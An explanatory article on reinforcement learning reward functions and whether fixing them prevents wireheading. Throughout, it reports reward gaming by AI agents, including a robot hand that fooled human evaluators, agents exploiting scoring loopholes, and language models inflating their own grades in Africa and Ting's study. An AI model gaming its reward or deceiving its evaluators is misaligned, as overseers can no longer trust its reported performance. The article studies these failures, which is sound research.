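# Fixed and modifiable reward functions in reinforcement learning, and how limits on exploration constrain the search for reward

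## How a reinforcement learning algorithm uses reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical scores for its behaviour, called rewards. The reward function is the rule or program that turns what happened into a reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train systems that play Atari games, control simulated robot hands and, more recently, solve mathematics and coding problems in text. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the agent's actions or estimates future reward.

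In most deep reinforcement learning, people write a fixed reward function, meaning that nothing the agent does during training can alter it. A modifiable reward function is one that the agent's actions can change, either directly or through the people who update it. The difference matters because of a long-standing worry called wireheading, in which an agent gets high reward by altering the reward function or its output. A fixed reward function seems to prevent this, but how reassuring that is depends on what the agent can do to its reward, what training lets it discover, and whether the trained agent aims at reward at all. People often confuse these questions, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how training works, especially how the algorithm uses the reward after a program computes it.

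### States, actions and returns

The standard formal description of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights, $\theta$. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, from start to reward.

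Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards from some step onward with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so discounting favours the quicker route. Textbooks often call the return the agent's goal. Mathematically, the return is what the algorithm optimises, but researchers dispute whether a trained network itself aims at reward.

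Language models fit the same framework. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checkable problems, treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each transition appends the new token to it. In Murphy's version of this setup, the reward is zero at every token until the last, when a grader scores the whole output, so a rollout is a complete answer with a single score.

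### Reward function, reward signal, environment, intended task

A guessing game from the same book helps distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when discussing reward. The game draws a secret number from 1 to 10, and a language model gets four guesses, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each miss. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the model runs out of guesses, it receives $1 - d/9$, where $d$ is the distance between its last guess and the secret number. It receives a penalty of 0.1 for output from which the game cannot extract a number.

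The environment is the game, including its secret number, turn counter and hints. The reward function is the scoring rule, and the reward signal is the series of numbers the learning algorithm receives, such as 1, 0.78, −0.1. The intended task is what the designer wants the model to do, presumably to find the number quickly. Even in this game, the reward function doesn't fully match the intended task, since a player whose last guess is always one off never wins but still averages a reward of 0.89.

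*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the gap between reward and the intended task with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The designer wants a clean office and rewards the robot for an environment free of messes. The robot might then disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with opaque material. Reward hacking is the general term for getting high reward without doing the intended task. The disabled vision also shows why the reward function (the scoring rule) and the reward signal (the scores it produces) need separate names. The rule is exactly as the designer wrote it, but the scores are wrong because the rule's input is wrong. A later fault, such as a program overwriting the stored scores, would corrupt the signal while leaving the rule and its inputs intact.

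Whether an agent can alter its reward depends on which program computes the reward, which machine that program runs on, and who or what has permission to change it. Diagrams of reinforcement learning are little help in deciding this, because the mathematics works whether the reward is computed inside the agent or outside it. In an opening figure, Murphy shows the agent computing reward internally by comparing its state with a goal, but in the formal Markov decision process the environment sends the reward to the agent.

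### One pass through the training loop

Those facts are easy to check for the guessing game because Murphy prints the training code. The model is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model with downloadable weights. The main script runs on a laptop and uses a software library called Tinker to sample from the model and update its weights on remote machines. One pass goes as follows.

1. The script resets a copy of the game, which draws a secret number and returns an opening text.
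2. The script puts that text into a prompt and sends it to the model. Back come the sampled tokens, with the log-probability the model gave to each.
3. The script turns the tokens into text and hands the text to the game's `step` function. This function extracts the guess, compares it with the secret number and computes the reward. It returns the next observation and the reward as separate values.
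4. The script stores the prompt, the output, the log-probabilities and the reward in a buffer. The next observation goes into the next prompt. The reward does not.
5. Once enough games have finished, the script works backwards through each one to compute the return at every turn. It then subtracts the average return across the batch and divides by the standard deviation. The result is an estimate of each turn's advantage, meaning how much better things went than usual.
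6. The remote service uses the advantages to compute a gradient and changes the weights. The loop begins again with the changed model.

Murphy played 32 games per pass for 20 passes, which took about twenty minutes. The average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.0, and the model's output shrank from about 900 to about 500 tokens per turn.

The reward code runs inside `step`, on the laptop. Whoever maintains the script can rewrite that code, but the model can't, because it only outputs text. The game parses that text for a guess, and nothing in the loop executes it as a program. So the code around the model keeps the reward function fixed, whatever the model is inclined to do. A coding task would need a closer look, since its loop does run what the model writes.

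The absence of the reward from the prompt is the normal arrangement and no quirk of this script. In Murphy's general notation, the policy computes an action from the agent's internal state, $a_t = \pi(z_t; \theta_t)$, while a separate learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ computes new weights:

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is an argument of $\mathcal{A}$ but not of $\pi$. The policy's input can still indicate how well it is doing. For example, a hint of "lower" in the prompt is good evidence that the last guess missed. Some agents also take past rewards as input. In a bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, the agent may keep a running estimate of each payoff, which it has to update from the rewards it has received.

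The scoring rule can be a hand-written formula, a learned model or a program that checks answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its output serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the usual checkers. The rest of the loop can stay the same when one kind of grader replaces another.

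### From a number to a change in the weights

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights directly, in whatever direction raises the expected return. The simplest is REINFORCE. Leaving out some discounting, its update for one action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The return $G$ determines how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $G$ is negative. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole step.

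The derivation shows why REINFORCE needs only the numerical value of the reward. The expected return is an average over possible rollouts, and the probability of a rollout is a product of policy terms and environment terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, and the return multiplies the gradient of the remaining log-policy terms. REINFORCE therefore never differentiates the reward function and does not need access to its code.

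Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives answer A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and answer B otherwise. The weight starts at $\theta = 0$, so the two answers are equally likely. One rollout produces A, and the grader returns 1. The gradient of $\log \sigma(\theta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta) = 0.5$, so with $\eta = 1$ the weight moves to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If the grader had returned 0, the weight would not have changed. If it had returned 1 because of a bug, the update would have been the same. The probability of B drops from 0.50 to 0.38, although the learner has no information about the reward for B.

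Updates from single rollouts are noisy, so practical methods reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, which makes the multiplier the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) typically trains a second network, the value network, to predict the return and uses its prediction as the baseline. PPO also clips the update, so once the probability of a rewarded action has grown by a set fraction, often around 20 per cent, increasing it further does not improve the training objective until the next batch of rollouts.

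For a large language model a value network is a heavy extra cost. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, drops it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and compares each with the group:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so a single lucky rollout has a large effect on the weights. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from that prompt despite the compute spent on sampling. Many training runs also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model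 at the start of training. According to *CDE* (2025), a paper on exploration in language models, clipping prevents large, unstable updates, while the penalty limits the total distance from the reference.

Value-based methods use the number differently. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step the algorithm computes a target $y$, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$, and moves the old estimate towards that target by a fraction $\eta$:

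$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1 - \eta)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Murphy traces this on a column of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom. All estimates start at zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it happens to step off the bottom, and the estimate for moving down from the lowest square becomes 1. In the second, the estimate for moving down from the middle square becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for moving down from the top square becomes 0.81. The estimates spread back one square per episode, and the table contains only zeros until the agent first reaches the reward by chance. Deep Q-networks, known for outperforming people at various Atari games, replace the table with a neural network and keep essentially the same update.

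Q-learning learns to predict reward, while REINFORCE uses reward to weight the actions the policy just took. Neither update rule checks where the reward came from.

### Agents with and without a model

All of these methods are model-free, meaning they learn from rewards they have received, without first learning to predict what the environment will do. A model-based agent has or learns the transition rule and the reward function, and uses them to plan, for instance by searching through imagined action sequences. The usual reason for using a model is efficiency, since model-free methods may need very many real interactions, which can be expensive.

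The difference between model-based and model-free agents also matters for tampering, because a model-based agent can predict a high reward for a course of action it has never tried. A model-free agent generally has to try the action by chance first, though a neural network may generalize from similar situations. The distinction is less clear for language models. A language model trained with GRPO counts as model-free because the algorithm fits no explicit model of the environment, but the network has learned a great deal from text about how the world works, and it can reason in its output about what an action would do.

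### Exploration

Learning depends on what the rollouts contain, so an agent that always took the action it currently rated best could settle on a mediocre one and never discover a better one. Exploration means trying other actions to learn what they yield. Exploitation means taking the best-looking action to collect its reward, which leaves less time for exploration. The crudest compromise is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent picks the worse-looking one 5 per cent of the time, however bad it looks. Boltzmann exploration instead bases each action's probability on its estimated reward. In Murphy's comparison, an action with an estimated reward of 4 against a rival's 6 is chosen 12 per cent of the time, and one with 1 against 9 is almost never chosen. A language model explores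 through the randomness of sampling its tokens, which tends to shrink during training, as it did in the guessing game. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. No real training run comes close to this, so an environment can contain a source of reward that has no effect on the policy because no rollout ever reached it.

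### After training

Training stops when the engineers end the loop and save the weights. The deployed system normally keeps only the part of the loop that turns observations, such as a user's question or a sensor reading, into actions. It runs no reward function and computes no gradients. With its weights frozen, the network stays the same whether its actions turn out well or badly. If such an agent altered the old reward code, its weights would not change, because no learning algorithm would be using the reward.

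An agent with frozen weights can still adapt a good deal. Murphy describes language-model agents that improve by adding feedback on earlier attempts, or relevant past examples, to the prompt. Some deployed systems also compute a kind of reward. A planning agent with a learned reward model uses predicted rewards to choose each move, and a language model can generate several answers and have a reward model pick the best. In both cases the score selects an output but does not update the network. Other systems keep learning while in use, so their training and deployment are not separate. Behaviour from deployment can also become training data later, since Q-learning and similar methods can learn from the logs of an earlier system. Behaviour that earned no reward when it happened may then receive one in the next round of training.

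## What a fixed reward function rules out and what it leaves open

The language model in the guessing game cannot rewrite its scoring code, but it could still collect a high reward without winning. A fixed reward function blocks only some ways of getting reward without doing the intended task. Whether it blocks a particular way depends on where in the training loop the agent interferes, if it interferes at all.

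### Four routes to unearned reward

Sensors or software feed the reward function, and the function feeds the learning algorithm.

Reward gaming exploits a gap between what the function rewards and what the designer wanted, without altering that machinery. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without the difficult lifting and placing. The function measured the height correctly, but height was a poor proxy for stacking.

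Input tampering corrupts the information that reaches the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The reward function still works as intended, but it receives false coordinates.

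An agent can also change the reward function itself. In another hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

Finally, an agent can change the reward signal after the function has computed it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning agent whose reward is stored at an address in its memory. If the agent can inspect and edit its memory, it can write the highest possible value to that address. The learning algorithm then receives a false reward, even though the function and its inputs are unchanged.

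These categories overlap, and their boundaries depend partly on the designers' judgment. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, since it corrupts the inputs to a reward function that hasn't changed. They also point out that nothing in a standard Markov decision process marks one part of the world as the reward function, so someone has to decide which part it is. In a grid where stepping on a tile changes what rocks and diamonds are worth, the step is tampering if the designers regard the tile as part of the reward function, but good play if they regard it as part of the puzzle.

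### What researchers mean by wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments from 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains. The rats stimulated themselves compulsively, neglecting food and sleep. Researchers who apply the word to software disagree about which part corresponds to the electrode.

The alignment researcher Leo Gao uses the term "wireheading" most narrowly. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, he reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal, such as setting the register that holds the reward. He lists changing the reward function separately, with meditation as the human example. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for tampering with the function's source code or its output, and this is the sense that threatens the idea of a fixed reward function.

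In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Marcus Hutter also discussed agents that wirehead through self-delusion, meaning that they manufacture the evidence they then observe. Everitt later wrote that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He now prefers "reward tampering", with subtypes for tampering with the reward function, the observations, or the preferences of a person who gives feedback.

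He wrote this in reply to Stuart Armstrong, whose definition is much broader. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. He says the AI is wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter, but also if it threatens the people who decide the reward, sets every barometer in the world to a high reading, or builds small pressurised domes around the barometers. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide does not count, because although that is also unwanted, it does raise the air pressure, on the same scale as the original goal. For Armstrong, an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring a goal instead of moving towards the goal. He accepts that "narrow" is a matter of degree, since the domes could grow and merge until one dome covered the planet.

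Whether a fixed reward function prevents wireheading depends on the definition of wireheading. It plausibly might under Gao's definition or that of Everitt and colleagues. It can't under Armstrong's, because the barometers are out in the world where the AI can reach them. The claim that ordinary agents can't wirehead and the reply that robots have fooled cameras may therefore both be right, under different definitions.

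### The argument that the agent has no option

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the idea that trained agents come to value reward itself. In a comment on the essay, one forum user explains why ordinary reinforcement learning agents can't wirehead, whatever they aim at. The argument, set out as premises, is roughly as follows:

1. People write the reward function.
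2. The function stays constant while the agent trains.
3. Rewriting the function is not in the action space, the set of actions from which the agent chooses.
4. So the agent can gain reward only by finding better state-action pairs, that is, better things to do in the situations it meets.

The commenter treats agents that have wireheading in their action space as a separate topic that doesn't apply to the vast majority of reinforcement learning agents. This view has considerable merit. An agent that plays an Atari game can move a joystick and press a button, and practice won't give it a text editor with which to change its reward function. The commenter also accepts that a fixed reward function can be a bad one, and discusses how easily a programmer can accidentally reward the wrong behaviour.

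People write most reward functions for games and simulated robots, though with a learned reward model they supply the examples and an algorithm works out the rule. In either case, an agent with permission to edit the file containing the reward function can change it. Human authorship also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what the function rewards. People wrote the Lego reward without foreseeing that an agent could earn it by flipping the block.

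Keeping the reward function constant matters more, because when people keep updating it while the agent trains, the agent can influence their feedback. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes how an agent that manipulates the person giving feedback also manipulates what the reward function becomes. Ending the updates stops the agent from changing the function through feedback. However, Majha and colleagues find ways for an agent to alter even a reward function that people program before launch and never update.

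The premise about the action space is the weakest. An action space lists the agent's possible outputs, such as joint movements, button presses or tokens, but not their effects. A cleaning robot has no action called "break the vase", but it can break one by driving forwards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects several cases of this kind. In one, researchers trained agents to control army units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled the units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over the fighting. The action space had no action for letting another program fight, but the agents could make this happen through ordinary movement.

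The conclusion that an agent gains reward only by finding better state-action pairs also fails to exclude wireheading, because it is true of every reinforcement learning agent, including any that wireheads. In the formal description of reinforcement learning, the state can include anything in the environment. If the environment contains the computer that runs the reward function, then editing the function on that computer is itself a state-action pair, and an exceptionally good one. Excluding wireheading requires the further claim that no action in any state can lead to a change in the function, which is the point in dispute.

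### Three senses of "fixed"

The argument seems stronger than it is partly because people use "fixed" for three different conditions.

| What "fixed" means | Condition | Can the agent still change the function? |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | The designers leave the function alone during training | Yes, if its actions can affect the stored function |
| Not listed | No single action in the action space is an edit to the function | Yes, if a series of other actions adds up to an edit |
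| Out of reach | No chain of actions leads to a change in the function | No |

The "out of reach" condition is easy to state precisely. Let $F_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$. The function is out of reach if

$$F_t = F_0 \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every sequence of actions } a_1, \ldots, a_t$$

A single sequence that changes the function breaks the condition, however long or unlikely it is. The other two conditions can hold even when such a sequence exists, so neither supports the conclusion that the agent has no option to change the function.

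Even if an agent can't change its reward function, the computed reward still has to reach the learning algorithm, so ruling out wireheading altogether means protecting that path too. Simulations by Majha and colleagues show why. They placed agents that plan ahead in grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, each containing a blue tile. In one version, stepping on the tile replaced the reward signal with the largest integer that the programming language could safely represent, around $10^{16}$. In another, it replaced the reward function with one that gave every square the maximum reward. Agents that could plan far enough ahead went to the tile in both versions, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Because the experimenters put the tile there, the result doesn't show how often real systems contain anything like it. It does show that agents can wirehead through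 ordinary movement, without a special action for rewiring themselves.

Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the outside world, and partially embedded if they can also affect things like its observations, reward function or reward signal. Embeddedness is the broader idea that an agent is part of the world in which it acts, and so is whatever computes its reward. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrast an agent outside a video game, which is the kind textbook reinforcement learning describes, with one inside the world it is trying to optimise.

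Every real agent is embedded to some degree. Amodei and colleagues observe that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed by a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that an intelligent agent may also be able to modify its own reward function indirectly, through its actions in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues hold that an agent in a sandboxed simulator, sealed off from the rest of the computer, cannot affect the specification of its task, whereas an agent in the real world potentially can.

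That distinction is useful but not absolute, because calling a simulator sandboxed is a security claim that no bug or permission lets the agent's outputs get out. Engineers can gather good evidence for this claim. Amodei and colleagues recommend formal verification, practical testing and isolating the agent from its reward signal, but they add that such measures will not catch every bug. Everitt and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences.

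Physical hardware is harder still to seal off. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, the usual means of keeping time. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that it wasn't oscillating stably. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The experiment used evolution rather than reinforcement learning, and the circuit didn't change the scoring rule. Still, the experimenters had a complete list of components and couldn't tell from it what those components could interact with.

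How much this matters depends on what actions the agent can take. A simulated walking robot could probably change its reward function only through an obscure software fault, whereas a coding agent with permission to edit the tests that score its work can do so directly.

### A bug in Super Mario World

The hardest case for the no-option argument comes from a video game in which every action is a button press. In January 2014 a player known as Masterjun submitted *Masterjun's SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution, playaround" in 02:25.19* (2014) to a website for tool-assisted speedruns. Players record these runs with an emulator, a program that imitates the console and lets them slow the game down, save their position and try again. Each recording lists the buttons pressed in every frame. Masterjun's lasts about 8,700 frames and uses glitches to make the console run instructions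 supplied by the player. A live event streamed the run, and Masterjun took this as confirmation that it works on a real console.

The tools were convenient but not necessary. Digital Trends reported in *Speedrunner transforms Super Mario World into Flappy Bird without hacking tools* that another player, SethBling, programmed a version of Flappy Bird inside Super Mario World using only a cartridge, a console and a controller.

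Suppose that researchers trained an agent on this game with the score as its reward. The reward function would be fixed in the sense of "not updated", because the researchers would not change it during training, and in the sense of "not listed", because the action space would contain only combinations of buttons. Yet some sequences of button presses would run arbitrary code in the console's memory, and that code could set the score to any value the game can store.

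Whether this would change the reward function depends on how the researchers set up the training. In a common setup, a separate script outside the emulator reads the score from the game's memory and turns it into a reward. If that script is the reward function, code running inside the game corrupts the script's input, which could make the reward worthless, but doesn't change the script. To change the script, the agent would need a second bug that let it out of the emulator and into the host computer. If the designers also count the game's own scoring routine as part of the reward function, the same button presses could rewrite that part.

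Everitt and colleagues label the example "partially real", which seems right. The bug exists, and people have exploited it, but they do not report a reinforcement learning agent doing so. Masterjun was deliberately looking for glitches and could save and retry at will. An agent that pressed buttons more or less at random would be very unlikely to find the same sequence. In practice, the commenter's conclusion could well hold for an agent learning to play Super Mario World, but the reason would be that training never finds the option, even though it exists.

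### Reward models with frozen weights

A learned reward model can be impossible to change and still give little of the reassurance people expect from a fixed function. For cases in which an agent could otherwise influence its own reward function, Amodei and colleagues suggest training the function in advance, without interaction with the environment, and then freezing it. This defence works if the agent can't reach the frozen weights, because it then can't rewrite the function.

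Mistakes in a reward model are harder to find than mistakes in a short scoring formula, which its author can read through. Nobody wrote the rule that the model applies. A large neural network learned it, and its mistakes often appear on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward function may give pathologically high values along at least one dimension of its input. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) raises a similar concern about "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

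A related experiment suggests how readily optimisation can find errors in a frozen network. As Dharna and colleagues recount, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained agents to play inside the imitation. Some agents learned to move so that the monsters never fired and fireballs that had begun to form went out. The real game does not behave like this, so the policy was useless there. The agents exploited the network's errors without altering the network. The parallel with a fixed reward function is imperfect, because the network modelled the environment and the agents had unusual access to its internal state.

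Under the four-way classification, an agent that exploits a frozen reward model is gaming it, because the function, its inputs and the signal are all intact. In practice, the distinction can seem slight.

The output scores highly because of its effect on the evaluator, regardless of its quality, and this might well count as wireheading under Armstrong's definition.

Developers also tend to freeze a reward function only temporarily. Krakovna and colleagues note that additional human feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model. If developers stop a training run, collect judgements of the agent's outputs and train a new reward model on them, the agent's behaviour has helped to shape its next reward function, even though it could not change the function during the run. Developers who never retrain the reward model avoid this, but the model's original errors remain.

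### Gaming a function that never changes

An agent can game a reward function without having access to it, so fixing the function does not prevent gaming. In an example from the commenter who made the no-option argument, a programmer wants an agent to get through a maze and gives it one point for every step closer to the exit. Several dead ends stop just short of the exit, and the agent learns to go to those.

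Some invented numbers show how this can be the best policy and not merely a failure to learn. Suppose the agent starts 10 squares from the exit, each step closer earns a point, each step away costs a point, and the discount factor is 0.99. A dead end lies nine steps away, one square short of the exit. The true route leads 10 steps in the wrong direction and then 20 steps back. The discounted returns are

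$$\text{dead end: } \sum_{k=0}^{8} 0.99^k \approx 8.6 \qquad \text{exit: } -\sum_{k=0}^{9} 0.99^k + \sum_{k=10}^{29} 0.99^k \approx 6.9$$

The agent earns a higher return by walking to the dead end and staying there. A bonus of 3 points for leaving the maze would raise the return for the true route to about 9.1, making it the better choice. The commenter proposes a similar remedy, with rewards that grow exponentially towards the exit and an extra reward for getting out.

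Rewards for intermediate progress are called shaping rewards, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each state a value $\Phi(s)$ and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the exit, the discounted total of these rewards is the same for every route through the maze, so the routes would differ only in the bonus for leaving. The programmer in the example left out the $\gamma$, which was enough to give the dead end the highest total reward.

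The best-known real case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

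The agent did all this by steering a boat. The scoring rule never changed, its inputs were accurate, and the score reached the learning algorithm unaltered. Armstrong doesn't consider this wireheading even by his broad definition, since driving around and hitting targets is what the agent was supposed to do in such a simple world. Dharna and colleagues argue that a designer could not have spotted the problem from the reward function alone. With a different arrangement of targets, or no lagoon, the same scoring rule would probably not have taught the agent to circle forever.

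This kind of failure can occur even when the reward function never changes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) compares two fixed reward functions, a proxy used in training and a true one that captures what people want. The failure is possible when the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true function ranks them the other way. In CoastRunners, the proxy ranks circling the lagoon above finishing the race, and the true function does the reverse.

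Keeping a flawed reward function fixed can even prolong the problem, because somebody has to notice the flaw, stop training and rewrite the function. In another StarCraft II experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which some units can regenerate. The agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again, and they had no reason to stop until the designers patched the exploit.

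### When the reward depends on sensors or self-reports

A reward function in a simulator can often read the exact state of the simulated world. The Lego reward, for example, could use the true height of the block. Outside a simulator, the function has to rely on cameras, microphones, GPS receivers or people's impressions. If $s$ is the state of the world and $O$ is the process that turns it into an observation, the reward is

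$$r = F(O(s))$$

Fixing $F$ does not protect $O$. Gao accordingly attributes input tampering to partial observation, meaning that $F$ can't distinguish two states of the world that produce the same observation. The agent only needs to influence what the sensors pick up, which it can do without access to the computer that runs $F$.

A simulated robot hand fooled its human evaluators in this way. The system learned its reward from people who compared video clips of its attempts to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues present the case as gaming, and the camera was working correctly. But Everitt and colleagues would count a picture placed in front of a camera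 as input tampering, and a hand placed there isn't very different.

An agent sometimes has a reason to avoid this behaviour. If it shares a sensor with the reward function, corrupting that sensor also deprives the agent of information it may need to earn further reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the two have separate sensors, because the agent can then deceive the reward function without impairing its own view. The evaluators watching the robot hand relied on a separate camera view, which made them vulnerable to this kind of deception.

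Language models can make the problem more direct, since some training methods have a model evaluate its own work. Africa and Ting (2025) tested the extreme case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, produce an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, and this rule stayed constant for all 500 rounds of training. The models had no access to the code that applied the rule, but they didn't need it because they controlled the rule's only input.

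Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under these conditions. Suppose an agent can always inflate its grade to get the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that chooses honest work for one step then gives up at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in expected reward. It can't make up the loss later, because an agent that always inflates its grade already receives the maximum at every step. The result holds for any discount factor below 1.

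The models behaved much as the proof suggests. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The gap was smaller for Mistral on simple arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

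Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the model interferes with how its reward is measured. By the narrower definitions it is input tampering, or arguably just gaming. In another condition, the models still graded themselves, but an external measure of accuracy determined the reward. The gap between grades and accuracy on summarisation was then about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward. So some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and a good part of the rest came from letting the models' own grades determine their reward, even though the rule for converting grades into reward was fixed.

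## Agents that can change their own reward function

The models in Africa and Ting's experiment inflated their grades without altering the rule that turned grades into reward. Other agents could alter the rule itself, and whether they would do so depends largely on whether they judge the result by their current reward function or the new one. Suppose a robot earns a point for each diamond it collects, and can rewrite its reward function so that standing still earns a thousand points. Standing still would earn a thousand points under the new function but nothing under the old one, because the robot would collect no diamonds.

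Most of the theory on agents that can change their own reward function concerns idealised agents, which predict the effects of their actions accurately and then choose the best plan. It covers what such an agent would have reason to do, but mostly not how an agent in training would come across the opportunity to change its reward function.

### A reward function that can change

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function stays the same throughout. Everitt and colleagues built a version in which it can change at every step. They write $\Theta_t$ for the implemented parameter, which is the setting of the reward function actually in use at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ for the intended parameter, which is the setting that would reward the intended task. Each state $S_t$ therefore has two rewards:

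$$\text{observed: } R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{intended: } R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

The agent receives only the observed reward. A further rule gives the probability of each new setting:

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$$

This rule includes the action $A_t$ because the agent may be able to change the reward function, and $\Theta_*$ because users may correct the function towards what they want. If $\Theta_{t+1}$ always equalled $\Theta_t$, the agent could not change the function.

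Developers sometimes want the reward function to change, as when they train a reward model on human feedback. They expect the implemented function to end up matching the intended one if certain conditions hold. For example, they may assume that the agent won't alter the source code or interfere with the feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking those conditions. Under this definition, avoiding a correction can be tampering, even though the function doesn't change.

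### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ may affect $Y$. A dotted arrow from $X$ to a decision means that the agent knows $X$ when it decides.

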